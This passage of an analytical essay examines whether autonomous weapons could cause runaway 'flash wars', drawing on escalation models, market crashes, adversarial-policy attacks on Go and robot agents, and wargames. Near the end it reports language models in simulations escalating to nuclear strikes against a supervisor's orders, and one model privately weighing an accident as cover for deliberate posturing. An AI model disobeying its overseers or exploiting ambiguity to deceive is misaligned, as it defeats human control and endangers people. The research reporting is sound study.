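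In this model, testing only one side's weapons reveals little about whether an exchange would grow. Suppose A's weapons answer each attack with *a* replies on average, and B's with *b*, a number A does not know. The exchange grows only if *a* × *b* is greater than 1. If A's weapons average 2 replies, the exchange dies out when B's average 0.4, because the product is 0.8, but grows when B's average 0.6, because the product is 1.2.

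A few harmless encounters would not settle the matter either, because *R* is only an average. If the number of replies varies randomly around it (following a Poisson distribution), about 42% of false alarms would die out by themselves even when *R* is 1.5. Three in a row would die out about 7% of the time.

In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*, Brown, Gould and Hamilton argue that without a way to halt escalation on all sides, human involvement may only delay it. But the model suggests that if B's weapons average 0.6 replies, A can stop the growth on its own by reducing its average from 2 to below about 1.67. A would have to do this in advance, without knowing B's average, and accept some attacks without answering them as its commanders might wish.

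### Why each side delegates more

If a person on each side had to approve every reply, each round would take much longer and a false alarm would be easier to contain. But a weapon that waits for approval may lose to one that doesn't. Altmann and Sauer point out that a drone without a radio link avoids the delay between an operator's command and the drone's response, which gives it an advantage over a remotely controlled opponent. They expect speed to be decisive on land, at sea and in the air. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and are critical of autonomous weapons, but supporters make the same point about speed.

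Robert Work, then the U.S. deputy secretary of defense, acknowledged the pressure in March 2016. Altmann and Sauer quote him as saying that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for tasks faster than human reactions, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, in which case "we'll have to make decisions on how we can best compete".

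Brown, Gould and Hamilton compare escalation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The comparison also fits the decision to delegate to autonomous weapons. Each government does best if it alone delegates, because its weapons then react first, and worst if only its rival does. If both delegate, neither gains a lead and both risk a runaway exchange, so both would be safer if neither delegated. But each government is better off delegating whatever its rival does, so both delegate.

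Work's remarks describe a slightly different situation, in which a government would hold back if it could be sure its rival was doing the same. Game theorists call this an assurance game. It is easier to solve, because reliable inspection would be enough. But outsiders cannot directly observe a system's level of autonomy, as Horowitz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Even a government that would prefer mutual restraint may therefore delegate because it cannot tell what its rival has done.

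### The fear of being struck first

Speed also affects how governments behave in a crisis. In the late 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of how mutual fear can lead to violence. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave. But each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to, and each knows that the other has the same fear.

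Governments face a similar problem when striking first brings a large advantage. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government expects losses of 30 if it strikes first, 100 if its rival does and none if neither does. To minimise its expected losses, it will strike first if it thinks the chance of a rival strike is above 30%. If faster weapons raise the losses from a rival's first strike to 200, the threshold falls to 15%. The rival can make the same calculation, which gives each side more reason to fear the other.

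A situation has crisis stability when rivals who want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first, even at a tense moment. Altmann and Sauer quote a 1985 definition by the U.S. Office of Technology Assessment, under which weapons are destabilising if they add incentives to attack "quickly before there is much time to collect reliable information". Their Cold War example is the missile with several independently aimed warheads, which increased the fear of a first strike and with it the pressure to launch on warning, before the enemy's warheads had landed.

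Several authors expect autonomous weapons to have a similar effect. Sauer argued in the Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016) that small, stealthy or very low-flying systems, including swarms, create new possibilities for disarming surprise attacks. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), citing Horowitz's 2019 article "When Speed Kills", raises the related concern that autonomous weapons could knock out command systems and nuclear weapons so quickly that a country might lose its ability to strike back. Horowitz writes in his 2026 article that fear of losing a conventional war at machine speed could by itself lead a government to put its nuclear forces on launch-on-warning or give local commanders authority to fire.

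Horowitz also gives reasons for doubt. An attacker would have to find all of a country's mobile missile launchers at once, pass their positions to its own weapons and hit them before they moved, while the defender was trying to hide them. Tracking submarines across an ocean would require advances in batteries and sensors as well as in software. He expects governments that are confident they could strike back to take fewer risks with AI than those that are not. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough evidence to test any of this.

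### Five imagined crises

Leys, then a law student at Yale, explored these pressures through five hypothetical crises, each based on real events. The scenarios show that autonomy could make some crises worse and others easier to end, but they cannot show how likely any outcome is.

Two of them involve opposing machines in the South China Sea. In one, an American F-35 fighter flies through airspace that China claims, with four autonomous drones as escorts. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort's software classifies it as a threat to the pilot, and the escort rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more drones. Leys expects less anger than if a pilot had died, but he also expects leaders to order patrols they would not have ordered with crewed aircraft, because no pilot is at risk. He concludes that autonomous weapons may make such crises more likely but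 less dangerous.

The other scenario begins when an American drone identifies the radar of an autonomous Chinese air-defence system as hostile and attacks it. Both machines are destroyed, along with the records that might have explained what happened, and fighting breaks out. The United States sends autonomous submersibles to sink any Chinese warship they meet, and then each side wrecks much of the other's communications. Two weeks later the two countries agree a ceasefire, but a submersible that is out of contact sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot recall the submersibles, and China breaks off the talks. Leys draws on Schelling's point that a threat works only if it comes with a credible promise to stop once the other side complies. He mentions the Japanese soldiers who kept fighting for years after 1945 because they did not know the war had ended.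 Unlike a lost submersible that can sink a ship, those soldiers were too few to endanger the peace.

Leys imagines robotic sentries replacing American troops on the Korean border. The troops deter an invasion partly because their deaths would force Washington to respond, and destroyed robots would not have that effect. The United States could restore the threat by programming the robots to attack automatically and cut contact with their commanders if enough North Korean soldiers crossed the border. But then a computer glitch or a large military exercise could start a war that no one could call off.

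In one Middle East scenario, a president considers threatening air strikes to protect refugees from a dictator's forces. Stealthy autonomous aircraft could carry out the strikes without risking pilots, which would make the threat easier to enforce and perhaps more credible. Leys adds that a dramatic success might prompt other countries to build their own such aircraft.

The remaining crisis begins when a Russian air-defence battery in Syria shoots down a Turkish military jet in Turkish airspace, killing several politicians. Russia says that the autonomous targeting system may have malfunctioned, and nobody can check the claim. Turkey asks its NATO allies to take military action. The United States, which wants to avoid a war, can treat the attack as a possible accident and call for inspections instead. Leys argues that when no one can be blamed for an attack, there is no one to retaliate against.

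### Telling an accident from an order

Russia's explanation helps only if Turkey and its allies accept it. Russia could also claim a malfunction if it had shot down the jet deliberately. Any attacker would use this excuse if governments always accepted it, so Turkey and its allies have reason to be suspicious even when it is true.

How strongly a government suspects that an attack was deliberate also depends on when it happens. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an accidental attack in any given week is 0.1%, and that the chance of a deliberate one is 0.01% in calm times and 5% in a severe crisis. An attack in calm times would then have a 91% chance of being an accident, while the same attack in the crisis would have a 2% chance. A government that assumes an attack during a crisis was deliberate may therefore be reasoning correctly and still be wrong about that particular attack.

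Software makes an accident harder to prove. Horowitz notes that it is difficult to show that a software failure was genuine. A government could release the weapon's data, but that might reveal how the weapon works, and its rival might suspect that someone had edited the files. The Pentagon's Defense Science Board suggested in 2016 that autonomous systems should keep an audit trail of what they did and why. Leys considers this useful but limited, since investigators can read the record only after the damage is done.

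Human mistakes can also be taken for deliberate attacks. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US government called it an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate, as The Forge recounts. When a crew makes a mistake, investigators can at least question its officers about what they saw and intended.

### Objections to the flash war idea

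Software may react in milliseconds, but missiles still take time to arrive. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour takes 6 minutes and 40 seconds to cover 100 kilometres. According to Altmann and Sauer, warheads would have arrived 10 to 30 minutes after a Cold War warning. A country whose forces can survive a first strike gains little by replying within seconds, and the risk of acting on a false alarm is a strong reason to wait. Horowitz suggests that software could even give leaders more time to think by recognising a launch sooner.

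This objection is weaker when a force expects to lose its weapons in the first attack. A missile battery under attack has to fire before the incoming missile arrives or not at all, so its software may respond to the launch rather than the impact. The other side's software may then respond to the battery's launch. Several rounds of missiles could be in the air before the first one landed, and people could stop only those that accept a recall order.

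Leaders can also choose not to treat a machine's act as a decision to go to war. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, but there was time to reconsider, and according to The Forge he cancelled it less than an hour beforehand. The United States carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radars and missile batteries instead.

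Future leaders may have less time, or may rely more on software when they judge what has happened. In *Promise or peril?* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, February 2026), McCauley argues that AI tools that support military decisions could change how people calculate the use of violence, and thereby the norms and thresholds of war. Brown, Gould and Hamilton give the example of an AI system that warns of Russian tanks entering the Suwalki Gap, the strip of land that connects Poland and Lithuania. With only minutes to respond and no time to verify the warning, commanders might accept the system's advice. These are arguments about what may happen rather than findings about how leaders have behaved, but they weaken the assumption that a person will always provide an independent check.

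Another objection is that losing a machine may provoke less anger than losing a person. Leys contrasts the American outcry when Iran detained ten U.S. Navy personnel in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized a Navy underwater drone that December. Erik Lin-Greenberg's wargames, which The Forge also discusses, suggest the same.

The Forge essay replies that governments take more risks when they have no crew to lose. In February 2018, an armed Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace from Syria and Israel shot it down. Israel then bombed the base it came from, Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16 during the raid, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. Russia had time to step in, and the exchange continued until it did. The essay claims that Iran would not have sent a crewed aircraft, which is a plausible inference. People made the decisions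 throughout, so the case is not evidence of runaway machines, but it does show that an exchange that begins with the loss of a drone can soon involve crewed aircraft.

An automated exchange can use up the weapons already within range, but a larger war requires governments to move forces, choose new targets and keep fighting for days or weeks. Horowitz adds that leaders dislike giving up control over escalation and that militaries want weapons that work, so both have reasons to avoid dangerous automation. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, mocks the long history of predicting war at machine speed by writing that it "is just 10 years away, and it always will be". American doctrine now takes the prospect more seriously, but a full-scale conventional war within minutes remains unlikely. A more plausible danger is a short clash that sinks ships and kills sailors, after which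 leaders must decide what to do while the public demands a response.

### Where the risk remains greatest

These objections are weakest where weapons take almost no time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If two swarms meet at that distance, most of the attacks may be over before their operators understand what is happening. Ammunition and range still limit the damage, so the clash is likely to be local.

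Directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and high-power microwaves, reach their targets at the speed of light, so there is no flight time in which to call off an attack. A laser may still have to stay on a target for several seconds to damage it. Electricity and cooling, rather than ammunition, limit the number of shots.

Cyber commands cross a network in a fraction of a second, and a program can be copied to thousands of computers at almost no cost, so flight time and ammunition do little to limit cyber operations. Range is not much of a limit either, since an automated counterattack may spread through connected systems far from the original target. Horowitz warns that some countries' nuclear and conventional forces may share command systems, which would put the nuclear systems at risk even in a conventional conflict. An automated cyber exchange that reached such a system could look like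 preparation for a nuclear first strike. Any missiles would still take minutes to arrive, but leaders might have to decide whether to launch their own without knowing whether their command system would keep working.

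## What financial markets show about competing algorithms

Rival automated systems react to each other every trading day on financial markets. High-frequency trading firms use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2014) cited estimates that these firms typically accounted for more than half the trading volume in American shares. Each firm keeps its programs secret, as an armed force would. But exchanges record orders and trades to a fraction of a second, so researchers can reconstruct a market accident in far more detail than most battles.

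### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The standard account of the most famous such accident is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures. The report traces the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies.

Prices had been falling all day and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or speed. It finished in about 20 minutes, although the company had once taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts.

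High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts. They hold contracts only briefly, so they soon began selling them, often to one another. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This "hot potato" trading increased the volume, and the selling program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume. If reselling raised that volume from 20,000 contracts to 60,000, the program's target would rise from 1,800 to 5,400, even though no new buyer had appeared.

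The E-mini lost nearly 5% in about three and a half minutes. The main share indices fell 5% to 6% in minutes, leaving them 9% to 10% below where they had started the day. Accounts of a 10% fall within minutes usually include the earlier losses. By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 E-minis remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the safeguard stops trading when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price by more than a set amount, which was six index points at the time. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades take place. Trading then reopens with an auction, as it does each morning. After the pause the price steadied, and by 3:08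 it had almost returned to its earlier level.

The pause did not cover individual shares, and some of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to figures quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

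### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff blamed the large selling program, which had started when the market was already fragile. In April 2015 the CFTC named another suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his home in London. It accused him of spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders (CFTC 2015). His software kept four to six very large sell orders in view and moved them with the price, so that they stayed at least three or four price levels away from the best offer, where they were unlikely to be filled. On the day of the crash it had run for more than two hours before the sharp fall, with close to $200 million of orders putting downward pressure on the price.

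Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. According to CFTC (2016), he also admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including 6 May 2010. His admission does not establish how much he contributed to that day's crash. CME Group (2015), which owns the exchange and so had an obvious interest in defending it, responded to the original charges by repeating its earlier conclusion that the futures market had not caused the crash.

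Aldrich and his co-authors doubt that Sarao was the cause. They examined every recorded change in the E-mini's visible orders and found that imbalances far from the current price, like the ones he created, had little or no effect on later prices. They consider the regulators' account consistent with the data. They concede that some program may have been set to detect such imbalances, but they could not check this without access to the programs.

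Kirilenko and his co-authors used confidential records that identified the account behind every trade. They classed the 16 most active intermediaries, out of more than 15,000 accounts, as high-frequency traders. This group never held more than about 4,000 contracts in total, so it could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. Shortly before the pause, the group quickly sold about 2,000 contracts, and the price fell further. Yet the statistical relationship between its trading and price changes was the same during the fall as on the three previous days, whereas slower intermediaries changed their behaviour. Testers who watched the high-frequency programs on 5 May, the day before, would have seen nothing unusual. The records omit orders that never led to a trade, so they cannot show whether any program reacted to Sarao's orders.

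Menkveld and Yueshen's article, also titled *The Flash Crash*, offers "suggestive evidence" for a further cause. Some traders normally keep prices in different markets aligned by buying in the cheaper one and selling in the more expensive one. When this broke down, the large seller had to rely on buyers in a single market.

These accounts disagree about what started the crash and what made it worse, but none attributes it to news about the companies or to a deliberate attempt to crash the market. All describe orders reacting to other orders until the available buyers could not keep up. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* notes that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without trouble. The essay compares modern markets to a nuclear power plant, much as Perrow might have. On that view, finding the trigger matters less than explaining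 why an ordinary trade could have such an effect.

### Crashes that last less than a second

The flash crash took minutes, long enough for people to watch it happen. The physicist Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for price jumps too fast for anyone to follow. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), an early version of the study they published in 2013, reports 18,520 such jumps in share prices between 2006 and 2011, or more than ten per trading day. Each was a large move, mostly in one direction, that took less than 1.5 seconds. The pattern changed for crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and upward spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds, which the researchers interpreted as an abrupt transition from a market of people and machines to one of machines alone.

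The price data show that the jumps happened, but their cause is less certain because the data do not identify who traded. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) attributes the same kind of event to market rules and the splitting of trade among many exchanges, and particularly to a type of order that lets one trader sweep through the available offers on several exchanges at once. A single large order of this type can cause a jump without any contest between algorithms, so the 18,520 events are an upper limit on the number of machine-against-machine accidents in the sample.

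Most of those programs followed rules that people had written, but more recent research looks at programs that learn. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji let self-teaching programs trade repeatedly in a simulated market. The programs learned to trade less aggressively, which kept their joint profits high, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. This suggests that weapons that learn can settle into restraint as well as escalation, at least after a great many rounds against the same opponents.

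### Knight Capital

A company's software can do enormous damage without a rival system triggering it. In the summer of 2012, Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, installed new software on only seven of its eight order-handling servers. On 1 August, incoming orders activated a disused function on the eighth server. The function kept sending orders to the market because it no longer registered that they had been filled.

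Over the next 45 minutes, according to an SEC order of October 2013, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and traded some 397 million shares. The firm lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and a competitor soon took it over. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. While trying to stop the losses, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which made those servers malfunction too.

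Knight's engineers had full access to their own machines and strong reasons to hurry, but their first attempt to fix the problem increased the damage. Someone using an off switch on a weapon would have to make the same kind of diagnosis, perhaps under fire.

### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker automatically stops trading after a large price move, so people can check what is happening and new buyers or sellers can arrive. The five-second pause in 2010 is the best-known success, but Aldrich and his co-authors question how much of the recovery it explains. During the crash, reports of trades in a large share fund reached the market later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were labelled as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. Aldrich's team calls this finding preliminary and accepts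 that the pause may still have been necessary.

After the crash, American regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes, with wider limits near the start and end of the day. If the price stays at the limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

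On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, circuit breakers on individual shares and funds stopped trading 1,278 times in 471 of them, mostly soon after the market opened. Many of the funds held baskets of shares. Traders normally keep such a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other, but they could not do so safely when trading in either might stop at any moment. Each breaker was sensible on its own, but together they interacted in a way their designers had not intended. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell by about 26%, while the index was down little more than 5%.

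Other circuit breakers stop the whole market. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 normally stops trading for 15 minutes. This happened on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. A pause cannot remove a real reason to sell, and on three of those days the index ended lower than when trading stopped.

China had a worse experience with trading halts. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the market twice in its first four trading days, the second time less than half an hour after opening, and the authorities suspended it. The likely cause was what economists call a magnet effect, in which traders who see a closure approaching rush to sell before it happens. Similarly, a limit on fighting that opposing forces know about in advance could give them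 an incentive to fire before it takes effect.

### How far the comparison with war holds

Secrecy makes it hard for trading firms, as it does for armed forces, to test their software against a rival's. Even investigators with complete trading records have had to infer how the programs worked. Armed forces guard their software more closely than trading firms do, and opposing forces share no common record of events.

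Autonomous weapons could also be deceived in the ways trading algorithms are. Sarao's orders resemble a decoy visible enough to draw a reaction but too far away to be at risk. The Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading* also lists "momentum ignition" among aggressive trading strategies. A trader using it tries to start a price movement that other programs will amplify. An enemy would have at least as much to gain from such tricks and no regulator to fear. The CFTC needed almost five years to charge Sarao, and researchers still dispute his role, but a government whose ship has just been hit may have only hours to work out whether a third party provoked the attack.

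The comparison with financial markets holds only partly for speed. Software can choose a target as quickly as it can choose a trade, but critics of the flash war idea point out that a trade is complete at once, whereas most weapons still have to travel to their targets.

The greatest difference between markets and war is that no one has the power to halt two hostile forces at once. The CME could stop all trading in E-minis at the same moment because every trade passed through its computers. A military equivalent would depend on both sides' cooperation. Exchanges could also cancel the most extreme trades of 2010, whereas a missile strike cannot be undone. Even the exchanges' power to cancel trades was limited. They cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks, and the firm had to bear nearly all its losses.

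In a market, people can also profit by reversing a crash. Accenture was worth about as much at 2:49 as at 2:46, so anyone who noticed a price of one cent had a reason to buy, and buying pushed the price back up. Attacks do not attract people who profit from restoring peace. On the other hand, traders made the crash worse by switching off their programs, because that removed buyers, whereas a weapon that switches itself off at least stops adding to the violence.

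Trading programs meet far more often than opposing weapons do. In the days before the crash, traders made roughly half a million trades a day in the E-mini alone. At that rate even very rare interactions soon appear, and firms can change their programs afterwards. Opposing autonomous weapons may hardly meet until a crisis. They then have fewer chances to trigger each other, but their owners also have little opportunity to find a dangerous interaction before it kills people.

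## Simulated contests and wargames

Opposing autonomous weapons have rarely met in battle, but researchers can simulate such encounters repeatedly. Some have machine-learning programs compete in games with a clear winner. Others ask experienced officials to manage an imaginary crisis, or have a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play a national leader. The researchers write the rules in every case, and several disputes over the results are actually about those rules.

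### Opponents trained to exploit one program

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave et al., 2020) studied simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete by trial and error. In one contest, a runner tries to reach a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The researchers kept the runner's software fixed and trained a new blocker solely to beat it.

Ordinary training looks for an agent that does well against many opponents, but the new blocker only had to beat one fixed opponent, the victim, as often as possible. Researchers call behaviour found in this way an adversarial policy. Finding one is comparatively easy because the victim never adapts, so the attacker can treat it as part of the environment. The new blocker needed less than 3% of the training its victim had received.

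The new blocker won about 86% of the contests without learning to block. It dropped to the ground and lay in a contorted position, and the runner staggered and fell over though nothing had touched it. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won almost every time, so seeing the blocker must have caused the falls. Blockers that moved at random or stayed limp did much worse. Unfamiliar behaviour alone was usually not enough to defeat the runner, and the researchers had to search deliberately for behaviour that would.

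In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. Their adversarial program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well. It led KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. More computing time did not remove the weakness, since the adversary could still win when KataGo made up to ten million search steps before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

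KataGo's developers responded by training it on examples of the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different neural network design. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an adversary newly trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring trick, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples of it but not the general idea.

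These results give a military less reason to rely on testing. The rule of three holds only if the trials resemble real use, and an opponent can change which situations a weapon faces. If a program mishandles one situation in a million, a tester who samples situations at random would need a million of them, on average, to see the error once, but an opponent who knows about the error and can create that situation can trigger it every time.

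An attacker has to play the target program a great many times to train an adversarial policy, so an army would need a captured weapon, stolen software or a good imitation. It could then train in private, and the enemy might discover the weakness only in battle. One trick beat several Go programs, which suggests that programs trained in similar ways may share weaknesses. An army might therefore find weaknesses in an enemy's weapons by practising on its own.

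When two secret systems first meet, neither side is likely to have an attack finely tuned to the other's weapon unless software has leaked. If real weapons behave like the simulated robots, most unfamiliar behaviour would not defeat them outright. Later encounters could be more dangerous, as each side collects recordings and wreckage to train on. Experience in use tends to make a weapon safer from ordinary faults, because its owner finds and fixes them. However, an opponent who is also learning may have had more time to study a weapon with a good record.

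Go differs from war in ways that help the attacker. Both players see the whole board, and a stone goes exactly where its player puts it. A drone trying to lure another through a precise series of moves would have to deal with wind, smoke and noisy sensors. But Tseng and colleagues point out that Go also favours the defender, because the task is narrow and the programs are extremely strong on average. A weapon in a crowded environment would have neither advantage.

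### Wargames with human players

Learned agents in a game have no incentive to avoid a wider war. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, used a wargame about a conventional conflict to study escalation. The players had autonomous systems in their forces and could decide how much autonomy to give them.

The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also used the autonomy settings to signal resolve and commitment. Giving a machine more authority can make a threat more believable, as in Leys's scenario of robot sentries in Korea, but it also leaves people less able to stop a mistaken response. A government that gives its weapons more autonomy to impress a rival may therefore raise the risk of a clash.

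RAND found that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, although allies may not see a switch to uncrewed forces as a weaker commitment. Leys likewise expected robots to deter less than troops. The researchers also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict.

RAND calls the study exploratory. Its lessons about escalation come from one wargame, and there was no otherwise identical game with slower machines to compare it with. A game's rules also set how fast and accurate its machines are. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), for example, adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. This required changes to the game's rules and engagement statistics, and different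 numbers could have produced different battles.

*Algorithmic Stability*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, had a comparison group. In early 2023 CSIS recruited 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience. They made decisions for Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with a nuclear rival, Purple State. The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group knew the extent of Purple State's military AI.

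Purple State followed a script, unknown to the players, that made it more aggressive each round. In the opening crisis, players chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. Purple State then attacked an airfield and a naval base in Orange State with cruise missiles, killing as many as 20 Orange State personnel and four Green State advisers. In the final round it struck Green State itself, including early-warning radars and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

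The groups did not differ significantly in their overall strategy, the force of their opening responses, which parts of Purple State's military network they wanted to attack, or how they judged the nuclear risk in either of the later rounds. They differed significantly only in their choice of military response in the final round. Players who knew the extent of Purple State's AI preferred limited strikes, while those who did not know chose heavier conventional attacks, reasoning that they had to escalate to end the crisis.

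Neither the similarities nor the exception is strong evidence. With about 14 or 15 players in each group, a standard test would miss even a very large difference, such as 25% of one group escalating and 75% of the other, about one time in five. The exception could also have arisen by chance. If there were no real differences and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one falsely significant result at the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. CSIS accepts that the study needs more observations.

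CSIS presents the lack of differences between the groups as contrary to the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But the experiment varied what players knew about a rival's AI, and the rival had AI in both groups. The experiment did not vary the speed of any weapon. Purple State followed a script, so no algorithm on its side could react to Green State's moves, and players had time to talk between moves. The game could not have produced a flash war under either condition, so its result does not contradict that of RAND's game.

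The players' discussions are more informative on this point. Those who knew about Purple State's AI considered attacking the systems that supported its leaders' decisions, partly to slow the crisis and keep Purple State from retaliating at machine speed. Some players in the other group feared that if communications were cut, Purple State's algorithms would give worse advice because their information would be out of date. Players in both groups wanted more surveillance of the region but realised that Purple State might see it as preparation for an attack. These experienced players looked for ways to gain time, but leaders can do that only if the weapons have not already acted.

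### Language models in the role of leaders

In some experiments, language models play the part of leaders or their advisers. They read a description of a crisis and choose a move, such as sending a message, mobilising troops or threatening a nuclear strike. They do not read radar signals or aim missiles, so their choices are not evidence of how weapon-control software would behave. The experiments are relevant because leaders may have to decide how to respond to a clash between autonomous weapons, and may ask software for advice.

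*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Rivera and colleagues, drew the most attention to the subject. They tested five models, having each one play eight imaginary countries over 14 turns while another model described the consequences of each turn. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five showed statistically significant escalation at first. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but most of the models showed rare cases of violent or nuclear escalation. The 2026 paper also cites research from 2025 on 12 newer models, which reports similar behaviour, including simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders.

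*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes longer contests staged at King's College London between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two imaginary nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Their 30 options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither saw the other's choice until both had chosen.

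At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear attack. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions for which Payne could observe a response. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession, even when it was losing.

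GPT-5.2 played differently when games had a deadline. With no stated deadline, it was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and the median of its highest action in each game rose from nuclear posturing to a level above threatening a strategic attack. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effect cannot be fully separated from that of other differences between the scenarios. Still, a model that looked safe in one set of tests was far more aggressive in another, and real crises often have deadlines.

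### How much of the escalation came from the rules

Payne's rules rewarded escalation. On each turn, the side that chose the more severe action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game outright. A model that made concessions while its opponent escalated would lose territory. The models' lack of concessions may therefore be due as much to the scoring as to their own tendencies.

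Accidents also made the outcomes more extreme. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe, and an accident could never make an action milder. At a 10% chance per action, 20 such actions would have an 88% chance of including at least one accident, and 86% of Payne's games had one. A critique on the discussion site LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that this rule produced two of the three instances of all-out war, both after GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme. It also objects that Payne's totals for each model include actions that accidents had made more severe.

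The objection is sound for all-out war, where the numbers are small, but GPT-5.2's own choices were not mild. In one of the two cases it had ordered an expanded nuclear campaign, and in the other it had given a final nuclear warning. The rule also reflected a real difficulty, because only the side that had the accident knew it was one. In its private reasoning, Claude considered using its own accident as cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. A rival who doubts that an attack was accidental may be right to suspect that the side responsible will try to take advantage of it.

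In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) got a different result with different rules. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, had AI players lead two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a menu. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the analysts gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons, the players still avoided war and dropped the demonstrations. When the analysts then told that country to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

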